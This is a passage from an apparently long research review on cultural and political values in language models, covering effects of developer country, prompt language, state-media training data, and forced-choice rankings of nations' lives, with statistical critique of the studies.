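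Other studies also point to different stages of training as the source of models' preferences. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites work in which preferences took shape during fine-tuning, the training that follows the initial learning from text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found an earlier origin for one difference between reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about agency, such as achievement and independence, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about communion, meaning warmth and ties to others. The original Llama and Gemma models already showed the same difference before anyone had trained them as assistants.

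A direct test would give one model several questionnaires in several languages at each stage of its training. Results from the earliest stages would be hard to interpret. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models trained only to predict text give nearly uniform answers once the order of the options is balanced, so a questionnaire may miss values that the model has already absorbed. Scenarios or free text might work better.

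### The case that country matters

*The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues, 2025) reports the starkest contrast. The researchers put 200 questions and scenarios to GPT-4 and to ERNIE Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu. In one scenario, an engineer called Meiling has to choose between working on a personal project that could make her career and helping her team meet a deadline. GPT-4 advised her to put her own project first, and ERNIE advised her to help the team.

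On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT-4 scored 1.21 for individualism and ERNIE scored −0.89. For power distance, the acceptance of unequal power, GPT-4 scored −1.05 and ERNIE scored 0.76. Both differences had p-values below 0.001. On an index of similarity to Hofstede's country scores, GPT-4's individualism score rated 0.91 for the United States and 0.45 for China, while ERNIE's rated 0.48 for the United States and 0.85 for China.

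The p-values concern the 200 questions and support the claim that these two models differ on questions of this kind, although each model answered each question only once. They are not evidence about other American or Chinese models. Even the match between GPT-4 and the United States is doubtful, because Luther and Brown used Hofstede's own questionnaire and found that GPT-4 was reasonably close to every country they tested except the United States. Fenech-Borg and colleagues also do not specify in their methods section which Chinese model they used, giving ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen only as examples.

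Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared DeepSeek R1 with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Each model was given short descriptions of 40 people and rated how similar it was to each one, which is a standard way to measure the values in Shalom Schwartz's theory. Segerer predicted that DeepSeek would score higher than the other two models on concern for the welfare of others and lower on power and achievement.

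The first prediction failed, but the second succeeded. The odds of a higher rating were about an eighth of what DeepSeek's ratings of other values would suggest (coefficient −2.08; e^−2.08 ≈ 0.12). The 95% interval runs from −5.28 to −0.10, so the reduction in the odds could be anywhere from about 9% to almost 100%. Only seven of the 40 descriptions concern power and achievement.

DeepSeek's explanations suggest a reason for its answers that has little to do with China. When asked whether it wanted to impress others, it replied that as an AI it had no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini also said that it had no personal desire to impress, but it reasoned that users and developers judged its performance, and chose "a little like me". The two models may have differed in how they applied a question about people to a chatbot, a possibility Segerer also raises. The comparison also mixes country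 with type of model, because R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers and GPT-4o does not. GPT-4o gave significantly higher ratings than Gemini overall, although both are American.

The study with the widest range of countries is *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024). It asked 19 models from eight countries to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model then read its own descriptions in new conversations and rated the writer's attitude to each person, from very negative to very positive. This is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is, because the first request is just to tell the user about someone.

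Buyl and colleagues tagged each figure with political positions, such as support for human rights or for the Chinese state, and averaged the judgements for each of 61 tags. One axis, from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation between combinations of model and language. A second, from criticism of China to support for a multipolar world with free markets, accounted for 11.3%.

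Models from Western countries were relatively favourable to figures associated with minorities, equality and human rights. Russian models were more favourable to those who supported Russia or the Soviet Union, and models from Arab countries differed most from the rest. When American models answered in English and Chinese models in Chinese, the American models were more positive about Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more positive about Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

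That last comparison changes both the country and the language. The regional averages do not fully separate the two either, because each model answered only in languages it supports, so the mix of languages differs by region. Each model also graded its own descriptions, so a difference could come from the writing or the grading. Having one model, or a group of people, grade all the descriptions would separate these two effects.

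Models from the same country also differed widely. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, both American, were at opposite ends of the political range. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was relatively favourable to the United States and Europe, and Baidu's model to China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, but they suggest that Baidu caters to the domestic market while Alibaba competes abroad. If so, a company's customers could matter as much as its country.

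### Larger panels find little difference

On the survey questions, Haslett and colleagues found a similarity gap in favour of Americans of about 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones. The developer effect was therefore 0.03, a tenth of the size of the general lean. They found no sign of a developer effect on the moral questionnaire (p > 0.7). The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did, although Chinese people rate it as less justifiable than Americans do.

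Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, tested five American and five Chinese models on Hofstede's questionnaire. They told each model to answer as an average person from one of 20 countries, and calculated

ratio = (the country's distance from the average of all countries) / (the model's distance from the country)

A model that always returned the worldwide average, whichever country it was told to imitate, would have a ratio of 1 for every country. The average ratio was 1.99 for the United States but 0.87 for China, so on average the models imitated Chinese people less accurately than the worldwide average would have. The Chinese models imitated Americans better than the American models did. These results show which people the models can imitate when told to, which may differ from whom they resemble without instructions.

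Luther and Brown found something similar. DeepSeek's two models were further from China than any of the others, at an average distance of more than 40 points per dimension.

These results do not directly contradict Buyl and colleagues. A Chinese company may take care over how its model describes Hong Kong's opposition but ignore how it answers questions about divorce. The developer's country could then have a strong effect on political topics and almost none on the values in these questionnaires. The results are harder to reconcile with those of Fenech-Borg and colleagues, because individualism is one of Hofstede's dimensions.

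### When several models are really one

A comparison of one American model with one Chinese model cannot separate the effect of country from the effects of company, size, release date and other differences. In Nguyen and Ahmad's coordinates, GPT-4o is 0.5 units from Yi-6B, a Chinese model, but 3.1 units from GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model. A researcher would find almost no difference between the countries by comparing GPT-4o with Yi-6B, but a difference of 7.1 units by comparing GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-3B.

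Averaging over the models does not solve the problem if some of them are closely related. The four Chinese models are on average 2.2 units more secular than the six American and French ones, but almost all of that gap comes from the two smallest Qwen models. Without them, it is about 0.25.

Three of the five Chinese models in Sukiennik and colleagues' study are also different sizes of Qwen2.5. If their scores had a correlation of 0.8, they would count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent models under the design-effect formula. The Chinese group would then be equivalent to roughly three independent models rather than five.

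In an extreme case, two Russian models, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave Didenko and colleagues identical answers. The panel therefore contained 19 distinct models under 20 names, and an average for Russia would have counted the same model twice.

A model's nationality can also be unclear. In a separate experiment on models' internal workings, Didenko and colleagues used A-vibe and T-lite, which two Russian companies built on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. A study could reasonably count them as Russian, Chinese or both.

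Models can also be related without sharing any parameters. Developers often train a model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. Haslett and colleagues note that OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this with GPT models, and that DeepSeek has sometimes identified itself as GPT-4. Even without distillation, companies in both countries train their models on much of the same web text.

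These connections can bias a comparison in either direction. Related models within one country make a difference between countries look more certain than it is, because the study has fewer independent cases than models. Related models in different countries make the countries look more alike. If Chinese companies trained on American models' answers, the small effect that Haslett and colleagues found would be accurate for the models they tested, but it would not show what a Chinese company would produce without American models to learn from.

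### How many models would be enough?

A claim about American and Chinese developers in general has to be tested with companies, or families of related models, as the independent cases. Suppose a researcher has k unrelated companies from each country and averages each company's models into one score. If country makes no difference, every way of labelling k of the companies American and k Chinese is equally likely to produce the observed gap. The researcher can therefore compare the real gap with the gaps from all the labellings, as in the permutation test for wordings. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of labellings.

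| Companies per country | Possible divisions | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

A study that tests models from only one company per country can't provide evidence of a difference between countries, however many questions the models answer. Even with four companies per country, the difference is significant at the 5% level only if every company in one country scores higher than every company in the other.

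Detecting a smaller difference takes more companies. By a standard approximation, a study needs 16/d² companies per country for an 80% chance of a significant result, where d is the gap between the countries divided by the standard deviation between companies in the same country. Four companies per country are nearly enough if the gap is twice that standard deviation, but the study needs 16 if the two are equal. Few countries have that many companies training their own models from scratch, so studies of this kind can detect only large national differences.

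Haslett and colleagues' panel is the best of those described here for this purpose, but its ten American models came from only four companies. Their regression also treated each pairing of a person with a model as an observation, giving roughly 77,000 observations for the survey questions from only fifteen models. A standard error calculated as if these pairings were independent is far too small for a claim about Chinese and American models in general. The usual corrections for grouping don't fully solve this, because they work poorly with few groups. Didenko and colleagues note that with 11 to 20 models, tests at a nominal 5% level can give false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

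Testing the general claim that models resemble their developers' countries would require more countries as well as more companies. China and the United States differ in many ways, including regulation and how openly companies release their models, so a difference between their models could have many causes. The natural test is to correlate models' scores with those of their countries' populations, which makes each country a single case. With the eight countries in Buyl and colleagues' study, the correlation would have to exceed 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level. Four of those countries had only one model each, which would make their scores unreliable.

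The models should also be similar in size, release date and use of reasoning, and should all answer in the same set of languages. Models with a shared origin complicate a comparison of countries, but they are useful for finding out what a developer changes. For example, two Russian companies built A-vibe and T-lite from the Chinese model Qwen3-8B. Giving all three models the same questions would show how far each company moved the original model's answers, and whether both moved them in the same direction.

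## Does the language of the prompt change the values a model expresses?

Comparing one model's answers in two languages avoids many of the problems of comparing countries, because the company and the training data stay the same. The main difficulty is translation, which can change what a question means.

In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, open models rated humans and AI systems on several qualities. They rated humans as more emotionally perceptive than AI systems in English, but rated the two about equally in Chinese. This difference may come from translation rather than culture, because the Chinese phrase, when translated back into English, seemed to mean being considerate of others rather than being sensitive to their emotions.

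### GPT-4 and ERNIE in two languages

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, studied two differences that psychologists have found between East Asians and North Americans. East Asians tend to give more priority to relationships and group norms (an interdependent orientation) and less to their own goals (an independent orientation). They also tend to pay more attention to context (holistic thinking) and less to separate objects and formal logic (analytic thinking).

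Lu and colleagues gave seven tasks to GPT-4 and to Baidu's ERNIE 3.5. They collected 100 answers in each language for each measure, starting a new conversation every time.

| Task | What the models did | Difference in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Three questionnaires | Rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" | More interdependent |
| Circles | Chose two circles to represent a person and their family or colleagues | More overlap |
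| Attribution | Rated how far personality or the situation caused someone's behaviour | More weight on the situation |
| Logic | Judged valid arguments with absurd conclusions, such as that cigarettes are healthy | More often rejected the argument |
| Change | Estimated, for example, how likely two fighting kindergarteners are to become lovers as adults | Higher probabilities |

MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) reports that the results held across measures and prompt formats in both models. In a more practical test, GPT-4 prompted in Chinese was more likely to recommend an insurance slogan about the customer's family than one about the customer's own peace of mind. In an analysis Lu and colleagues call exploratory, telling the models in English to answer as a Chinese person moved their answers towards those they gave in Chinese.

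*A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Zhang and Lu described the effects as medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. Those standards may not carry over to models. Behavioural scientists often divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which gives Cohen's d. In a study of people, the standard deviation measures how much they differ from each other, but in a study of 100 runs of one model, it measures how much the model's answers vary between runs, which can be very little. Suppose an average rating rises from 4.0 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. If the standard deviation is 1.2, d is 0.17, which is small. If it is 0.1, the same change gives a d of 2, which is very large.

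The small number of questions also limits the evidence. According to the critics discussed next, Lu and colleagues' tasks had only 4 to 12 items each and were run at temperature zero. At that setting a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so 100 answers to each of four items may contain little more information than one answer to each.

### The retest

In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) argue that the results depend on the particular models and tasks. They tested four American models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4) and four Chinese ones (DeepSeek V3, ERNIE 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 30B). They report that they wrote their own items because Lu and colleagues had not released theirs.

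The table gives the average rating in Chinese minus the average rating in English. The third experiment used yes-or-no questions.

| Experiment | Items per language | Scale | Average difference | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will things improve? | 60 | 0 to 1 | 0.005 (p = 0.15) | DeepSeek (+0.025), Qwen (+0.015) |
| Personality or situation? | 30, with four ratings each | 1 to 7 | 0.023 (p = 0.24) | Qwen (+0.567), GPT-4.1 (−0.183), ERNIE (−0.175) |
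| Is the conclusion acceptable? | 30 | Yes or no | 0.000 (p = 1.00) | None |
| How will a relationship develop? | 30 | 1 to 7 | −0.004 (p = 0.92) | Kimi (−0.30), GPT-4.1 (+0.23) |

In a small extra test with circles, only ERNIE's choices depended on the prompt's language. This partly agrees with the original study. Sun and Wang conclude that language has a minimal effect.

Their data better fit an effect that differs from model to model. In the three experiments with ratings, 7 of the 24 comparisons within a model are significant, when chance alone would produce about one. Four of the seven differences are positive and three are negative, so they largely cancel out in the averages. In the second experiment, the average of 0.023 combines a large rise for Qwen with an average fall of 0.055 for the other seven models. The retest therefore counts against a shift shared by all models, but it does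 not rule out an effect on some of them.

A non-significant result is also weak evidence that an effect is absent. An equivalence test can provide stronger evidence. The researcher decides in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus and plus that amount.

Sun and Wang did not report such a test, but we can approximate one from their differences and p-values. In the first experiment, the interval for the average over all models runs from about −0.001 to 0.011. If the smallest difference that matters is 0.02, language has no meaningful effect on that average. The result is less clear for single models. In the fourth experiment, Grok's difference was −0.13 with a p-value of 0.35, which gives an interval from about −0.37 to 0.11, so language might have no effect on Grok or might shift it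 by a third of a point.

### Did the retest measure the same things?

Even a precise estimate of zero is informative only if the experiment measures what the original study measured. The retest's first and largest experiment was meant to replace the three questionnaires on collectivism. In its example item, two people are in conflict and the model must judge how likely their relationship is to improve. The answer may reflect optimism or a belief that people change, but it is little evidence of whether the model thinks the group should come before the individual. The experiment therefore hardly tests the finding that the models were more interdependent in Chinese.

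In the second experiment, Sun and Wang told the models, in both languages, to respond as an average Chinese person. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction made English answers resemble Chinese ones, so Sun and Wang's instruction could have removed the difference they were testing for.

Sun and Wang's printed instructions for rating four statements tell the model not to assume anything about personality or the environment that the scenario leaves out, and to choose the neutral rating of 4 if there isn't enough detail. This is also a problem because attribution tasks depend on people making such assumptions. The results give only one average rating per model and language. If that average combines statements about personality with statements about the situation, it can hide a shift from one to the other. For example, ratings of 5 for personality and 3 for the situation have the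 same average as two ratings of 4.

The third experiment is hard to interpret. The methods section describes logical arguments that either fit collectivist values or conflict with them, but the results compare knowledge questions with reasoning questions. The models answered 40% of the knowledge questions and 34% of the reasoning questions correctly, which is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions.

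Sun and Wang's other changes probably matter less. They set the temperature to zero, but Lu and colleagues report doing the same. They also asked the models for reasons, which might have made the answers more deliberate. But their printed output format puts the score before the reasons, so a model that follows that order has already given its score by the time it writes its reasons.

Sun and Wang sent their criticism to *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study. By their account, the journal declined it because it did not clarify the study further or challenge the conclusions strongly enough. That is reasonable for the narrow claim about GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, since Sun and Wang tested neither model. It is less convincing for the broader claim that generative AI has these tendencies, because Sun and Wang included newer models from both companies in their retest and found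 no consistent pattern. Three months after the retest appeared, Zhang and Lu themselves told Dolan that readers should be cautious about applying the results to other models or versions.

### Opposite shifts in ERNIE and GPT-4o

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared newer models from the same two companies, ERNIE 4.5 and GPT-4o, in both languages. For drawing tasks, they used the companies' image generators, iRAG-1.0 and DALL-E 3. They ran each of eight tasks 100 times for every combination of model and language, at a temperature of 1.

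The table shows averages over both models for most of the measures. The last column compares the difference between languages with the difference psychologists have found between North Americans and East Asians. High-arousal feelings include excitement, and low-arousal ones include calm.

| Measure | English | Chinese | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in a drawn landscape | 8.91 | 10.71 | Same direction |
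| Objects mentioned when describing a picture | 10.90 | 10.06 | Opposite direction |
| Blaming individuals for a problem at work | 4.74 | 4.68 | Same direction |
| Blaming the group or situation | 2.93 | 3.05 | Same direction |
| Pairing things by relationship (seagull and sky) rather than category (seagull and dog) | 7.04 | 7.10 | No significant difference |
| Ideal frequency of high-arousal positive feelings | 4.52 | 4.12 | Same direction |
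| Ideal frequency of low-arousal positive feelings | 4.93 | 4.72 | Opposite direction |

The attribution results agree with those of Lu and colleagues, but the differences are only 0.06 and 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. The difference in blaming individuals also came from ERNIE, since GPT-4o's ratings did not change significantly.

Hu and colleagues take the pairing result to mean that the models probably relate concepts in the same way in both languages. Their other figures contradict this. The score of ERNIE, the Chinese model, fell from 6.78 in English to 5.30 in Chinese. Since each model contributed half the answers, GPT-4o's score must have risen from 7.30 to 8.90. Both models changed by about 1.5 points, but in opposite directions, so the average barely changed. Only GPT-4o changed in the direction that research on people would predict.

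The results on feelings may have more to do with how the models use the scale. In English, they rated both excitement and calm higher, and ERNIE gave calm the maximum of 5 in every run. Subtracting one rating from the other should remove a general preference for high numbers. The models preferred calm to excitement by 0.41 points in English and 0.60 in Chinese, a difference in the same direction as in people. But ratings for calm had almost no room to rise in English, and this limit alone could explain the difference between the languages.

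### The language or the country?

When someone writes in Hindi, a model may respond to the language itself or infer that the user is from India. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* tried to separate the two. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave ageing parents for a job abroad. The users came from ten countries, and the prompts took four forms:

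- English, with no country mentioned
- the local language, with no country mentioned
- the local language, with a sentence such as "I am from India"
- English, with the same sentence

Two other language models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The user names the same country in the last two forms, so comparing them isolates the effect of language. Claude's advice was 0.144 points less individualist in the local language (p = 0.017), while Gemini's was 0.139 points more individualist (p = 0.034). GPT-5.4's was 0.094 points more individualist, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.097).

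These effects are small, and correcting for testing three models would lower the significance threshold to 0.0167, which even Claude's result narrowly misses. The study describes GPT-5.4 as responding to the stated country regardless of language, but its shift is close to Gemini's, so the evidence for treating the two models differently is weak.

The translations came from Google Translate, and the graders might judge Hindi or Korean replies differently from English ones. But these problems would tend to move all the models' scores in the same direction, so they do not easily explain why Claude's and Gemini's scores moved in opposite directions.

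Naming the country had a larger average effect than changing the language. In the eight languages other than English, naming the country lowered the individualism score by about 0.17 points, averaged over the three models. With the country named, switching from English to the local language raised the score by less than 0.04. Advice to users from China scored 3.50 in both English and Chinese when the prompt named the country, but 3.95 in Chinese when it did not. This supports the suspicion that Sun and Wang's instruction to answer as a Chinese person left little room for the prompt's language to affect the answers.

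The comparison closest to Lu and colleagues' design is between the first two forms, which mention no country. All three models were less individualist in the local languages than in English, as Lu and colleagues would predict, but only Gemini's confidence interval excluded zero. The English baseline also contained only ten answers per model, and the graders knew which country each user was supposed to come from.

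The language of a prompt and the country it describes can also have opposite effects, so writing in Chinese is not equivalent to telling the model that the user is Chinese. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses to culturally anchored ...*, GPT-4o rated the depression of someone described as possibly depressed. Its rating was lower in Chinese than in English (66.7 against 68.2), but higher when the story was about people in China than about people in the United States (68.6 against 66.3). Language had a much larger effect on whether GPT-4o would recommend a therapist (72.3 in Chinese against 81.2 in English), and the country had no significant effect on that recommendation.

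### Political writing in sixteen languages

It is hard to tell from two languages whether a difference is typical. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages, including Swahili, Thai and Greek, on 14 topics such as democracy, immigration and renewable energy. The models included GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.

Amayuelas and colleagues had each model write ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones, for each language and topic. They converted every passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish that model's passages for the position from those against it, and used it to place the neutral passages on a scale from −1 to 1. The average of these scores is the model's neutral point for that language and topic.

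They then divided the variance of the passages' scores into parts. Differences between passages within the same combination, each of which came from a differently worded prompt, accounted for 88%. The remaining 12% was systematic:

| Source | Share of systematic variance | Share of all variance |
|---|---|---|
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 62% | 7.4% |
| Topic | 26% | 3.1% |
| Anything involving the model | 12% | 1.4% |

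Language explained about five times as much of the variation as the choice of model did, but much less than the wording of the prompt. The study bases its claims on averages over ten passages, which reduce but do not eliminate the noise from wording.

Most of the language effect depended on the topic. Differences between languages that were consistent across topics accounted for only 1.0% of all variance, while differences that varied by topic accounted for 6.4%. A study that averages over topics can easily miss such an effect. Language mattered most for democracy and gender and least for renewable energy, but value-laden topics overall were not significantly more affected than technical ones.

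The models also resembled each other. The average pattern of ten models correlated with the eleventh's at 0.61, or about 0.9 after correcting for noise. A shift that all models share leaves their order unchanged, which fits the close agreement between the English and Russian rankings in Didenko and colleagues' study.

The pattern matched the cultural values of the languages' speakers no better than chance. The language of a prompt can therefore change what a model writes without bringing its answers closer to the views of that language's speakers.

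Translation could still explain part of the result. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the prompts once, and all 11 models received those translations, so an odd word choice in Thai would affect all of them. Amayuelas and colleagues estimated how much wording matters by comparing near-synonyms such as "about" and "regarding". Changing the synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163, changing the language by 0.284 and changing the model by 0.085. They argue that translation choices could explain the language effect only if they mattered much more than the choice of synonym.

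That may be less demanding than it sounds, because another translation would change several phrases. If three phrases had independent effects as large as the synonyms', they would move the neutral point by √3 × 0.163, or 0.28. The other phrases probably matter less, since a check of the translations found that the synonyms were the riskiest part. A second, independent translation would settle the question.

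The scale also changes with the language, because the classifier learns from passages that the model wrote in that language. If a model's arguments against immigration are milder in Greek than in English, its neutral point may move even if its neutral passages are equivalent in the two languages. The study therefore measures where a model's neutral passages fall between its own two extremes, rather than which side the model favours.

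### Answers about China

The clearest effects of language concern governments. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies on whether state-controlled media affects models through their training data.

They first searched for such material in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Commercial models could complete 3% to 10% of distinctive phrases from such media after seeing the first half, which suggests they had encountered the text in training. The share can be high in languages with less text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made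 up 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

The causal evidence comes from an experiment in which Waight and colleagues further trained copies of Meta's Llama 2 13B on different Chinese texts: news scripted by the state, other state-controlled news, and general web pages. They asked each model about China's leaders, institutions and politics. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer in Chinese than the original model did nearly 80% of the time. Scripted news had a larger effect than other state-controlled news, which had a larger effect than general web pages. The content of the texts therefore mattered, not only the additional training in Chinese.

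Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate ...* that the change was easy to see with 64,000 articles. The original model agreed that China is an autocracy, while the retrained one described it as democratic.

The experiment shows that state media can change a model's answers, but not how much it has changed the answers of commercial models. Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese state media, and the copies were trained on a high concentration of it at the end. In a commercial model's training data, the same material is mixed with vast amounts of other text, and the company then trains the model further as an assistant.

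Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions in English and Chinese and compared the answers. Without a language effect, the Chinese answer should be more favourable about half the time. For questions about China's leaders and institutions, it was more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Language models judged those answers, but nine human raters who compared GPT-3.5's answers reached a similar figure, 75.3%. For questions that were not about China, the human ratings did not differ meaningfully from chance, although a general tendency to write more positively in Chinese would have affected those answers too.

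The effect has persisted in newer models. *Model Audit*, the researchers' follow-up, put 828 questions to nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. The follow-up excluded questions that a model refused in either language, which removed 22.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro's gap was small, at 59%, because its English answers were already strongly favourable to China. A small difference between languages can therefore mean that a model is equally one-sided in both.

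*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reached a similar result by a different method. It tested models that process images as well as text, and counted how often their answers presented a topic in line with the Chinese state's position. The models did so in 16.0% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of answers to English ones. Two language models each graded all the answers, and both sets of grades showed a higher rate in Chinese for every model tested.

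### Training data or later training?

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares seven open models before and after their developers trained them as assistants, and attributes geopolitical bias mainly to that later training. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese made five of the seven assistants more favourable to China, but this result is not statistically significant (p = 0.45).

But results from the versions before that training support Waight and colleagues' explanation. All seven were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81 on the study's scale. If each had an even chance of moving either way, all seven would move in the same direction only 1.6% of the time. The companies' later training may determine how favourable a model is to China overall, while the text it learned from produces at least part of the difference between languages. Later training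 can also hide that difference, as it did with Qwen's assistant, which was so favourable in English that it had little room to become more so in Chinese.

Other countries show a similar pattern. Waight and colleagues compared answers in English and in the main local language for 37 countries. Where the press was less free, the models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, but it is what one would expect from the experiment with Llama.

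Models give more favourable answers about China when prompted in Chinese, and this is the most robust language effect in this literature. It appears in American and Chinese models, in versions from 2024 and 2026, and with both human and automated graders, and an experiment supports a causal explanation. The prompt's language also affects what models write about democracy and gender, although nobody has yet repeated that result with a second translation. The evidence that prompting in Chinese makes models more collectivist or holistic is much weaker, because newer models often shift in different directions.

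A better test of that last claim would use the original questionnaires in at least six English wordings, each with its own independent Chinese translation. The prompts should not mention a country or assign a role. For each model, researchers would calculate the difference between the English and Chinese answers for each pair of wordings, then apply the sign-flipping test described earlier, which cannot reach significance with fewer than six pairs. They should report each model separately, since an average near zero could again result from a rise in one model and a fall in another.

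## Do models value some nations above others?

A model can favour a country's government without favouring its people. Researchers have mostly tested whether models favour some countries' people through forced choices, in which the model is told to pick one of two options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, inferred from such choices that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Among eleven countries, GPT-4o ranked lives in Nigeria highest, followed by Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

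In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million comparison questions, such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" They concluded that ChatGPT favours the Global North, the mostly rich countries of Europe, North America and parts of Asia and the Pacific. For example, France ranked first for artsy people and good bread, and Chad ranked last for smart people.

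The two rankings are nearly opposite, but they measure different things. A model can rate Nigeria's bread poorly and still choose to save Nigerians. The University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) attributes the pattern in Kerche and colleagues' study to biases in the training data, which cover rich countries more fully. That would explain what a model associates with a country, but not how much it values the people there.

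### From choices to an exchange rate

Kerche and colleagues asked about each pair of countries in both orders. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model chose it neither time. If the answer changed with the order, neither country's score changed. For example, if X beats Y and Z in both orders, and the choice between Y and Z depends on the order, X scores 2 and the others score −1 each. With 197 countries, each trait took 38,612 questions, and scores could run from −196 to 196.

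This gives an order but no exchange rate. For that, Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and fitted a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. It treats the utility of an outcome, meaning how much the respondent wants it, as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ²_x + σ²_y)]

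where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A computer finds the means and variances that best reproduce the model's choices.

The outcomes also varied in number, such as 10 or 100 lives from a given country. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

and then worked out how many lives from one country had the same utility as a given number from another. If two countries have the same slope a, one life from X is worth e^((b_X − b_Y)/a) lives from Y.

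In an invented example, a model saves ten people from country X rather than ten from country Y in 14 of 20 answers. If the square root in Thurstone's formula is 1, the gap in utility is 0.524, since Φ(0.524) = 0.70. The model also saves 100 people from Y rather than ten from Y in 17 of 20 answers, so saving ten times as many people adds 1.036 to the utility. One life from X is therefore worth 10^(0.524/1.036), or about 3.2, lives from Y.

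The next table keeps the choice between the two countries at 14 of 20 and changes only how often the model saves the larger group.

| Saves 100 from Y rather than 10 from Y | Gap in utility | Lives from Y worth one from X |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 20 | 0.385 | 23 |
| 17 of 20 | 1.036 | 3.2 |
| 19 of 20 | 1.645 | 2.1 |

A large exchange rate can therefore mean that a model strongly prefers one country, or that the number of lives has little effect on its answers. The rate is also sensitive to chance. If 12 of the 20 answers favoured X instead of 14, the rate would fall from 3.2 to 1.8, and if 16 did, it would rise to 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues combined many pairs, which reduces this error, and dropped any group whose utilities did not fit the curve well.

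Their best evidence that the utilities mean something is that, on 500 varied outcomes, the utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices between held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. But the outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth, and a model can choose consistently between such different outcomes without having a settled preference between Italians and Germans.

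Thurstone's formula also produces a single ranking even if some choices are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's choices were circular in about 2.5% of sampled triples. Kerche and colleagues report that every model they tested made some circular choices, so they compared every pair directly.

### Letting the model decline to choose

Khan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o had ranked lives by country only because it had no option to call them equal. They asked it to choose between saving a person from one country and a person from another, for every pair of the same eleven countries, in both orders and three times. One version of the question used a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and the other omitted that option. They kept the original study's temperature of 1.

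With the middle option, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison, so all eleven countries had identical scores. Without it, a ranking appeared.

Khan and colleagues take this to mean that the format largely creates the preferences. A model with no preference must still give an answer, and a weak association with a country's name may be enough to decide it.

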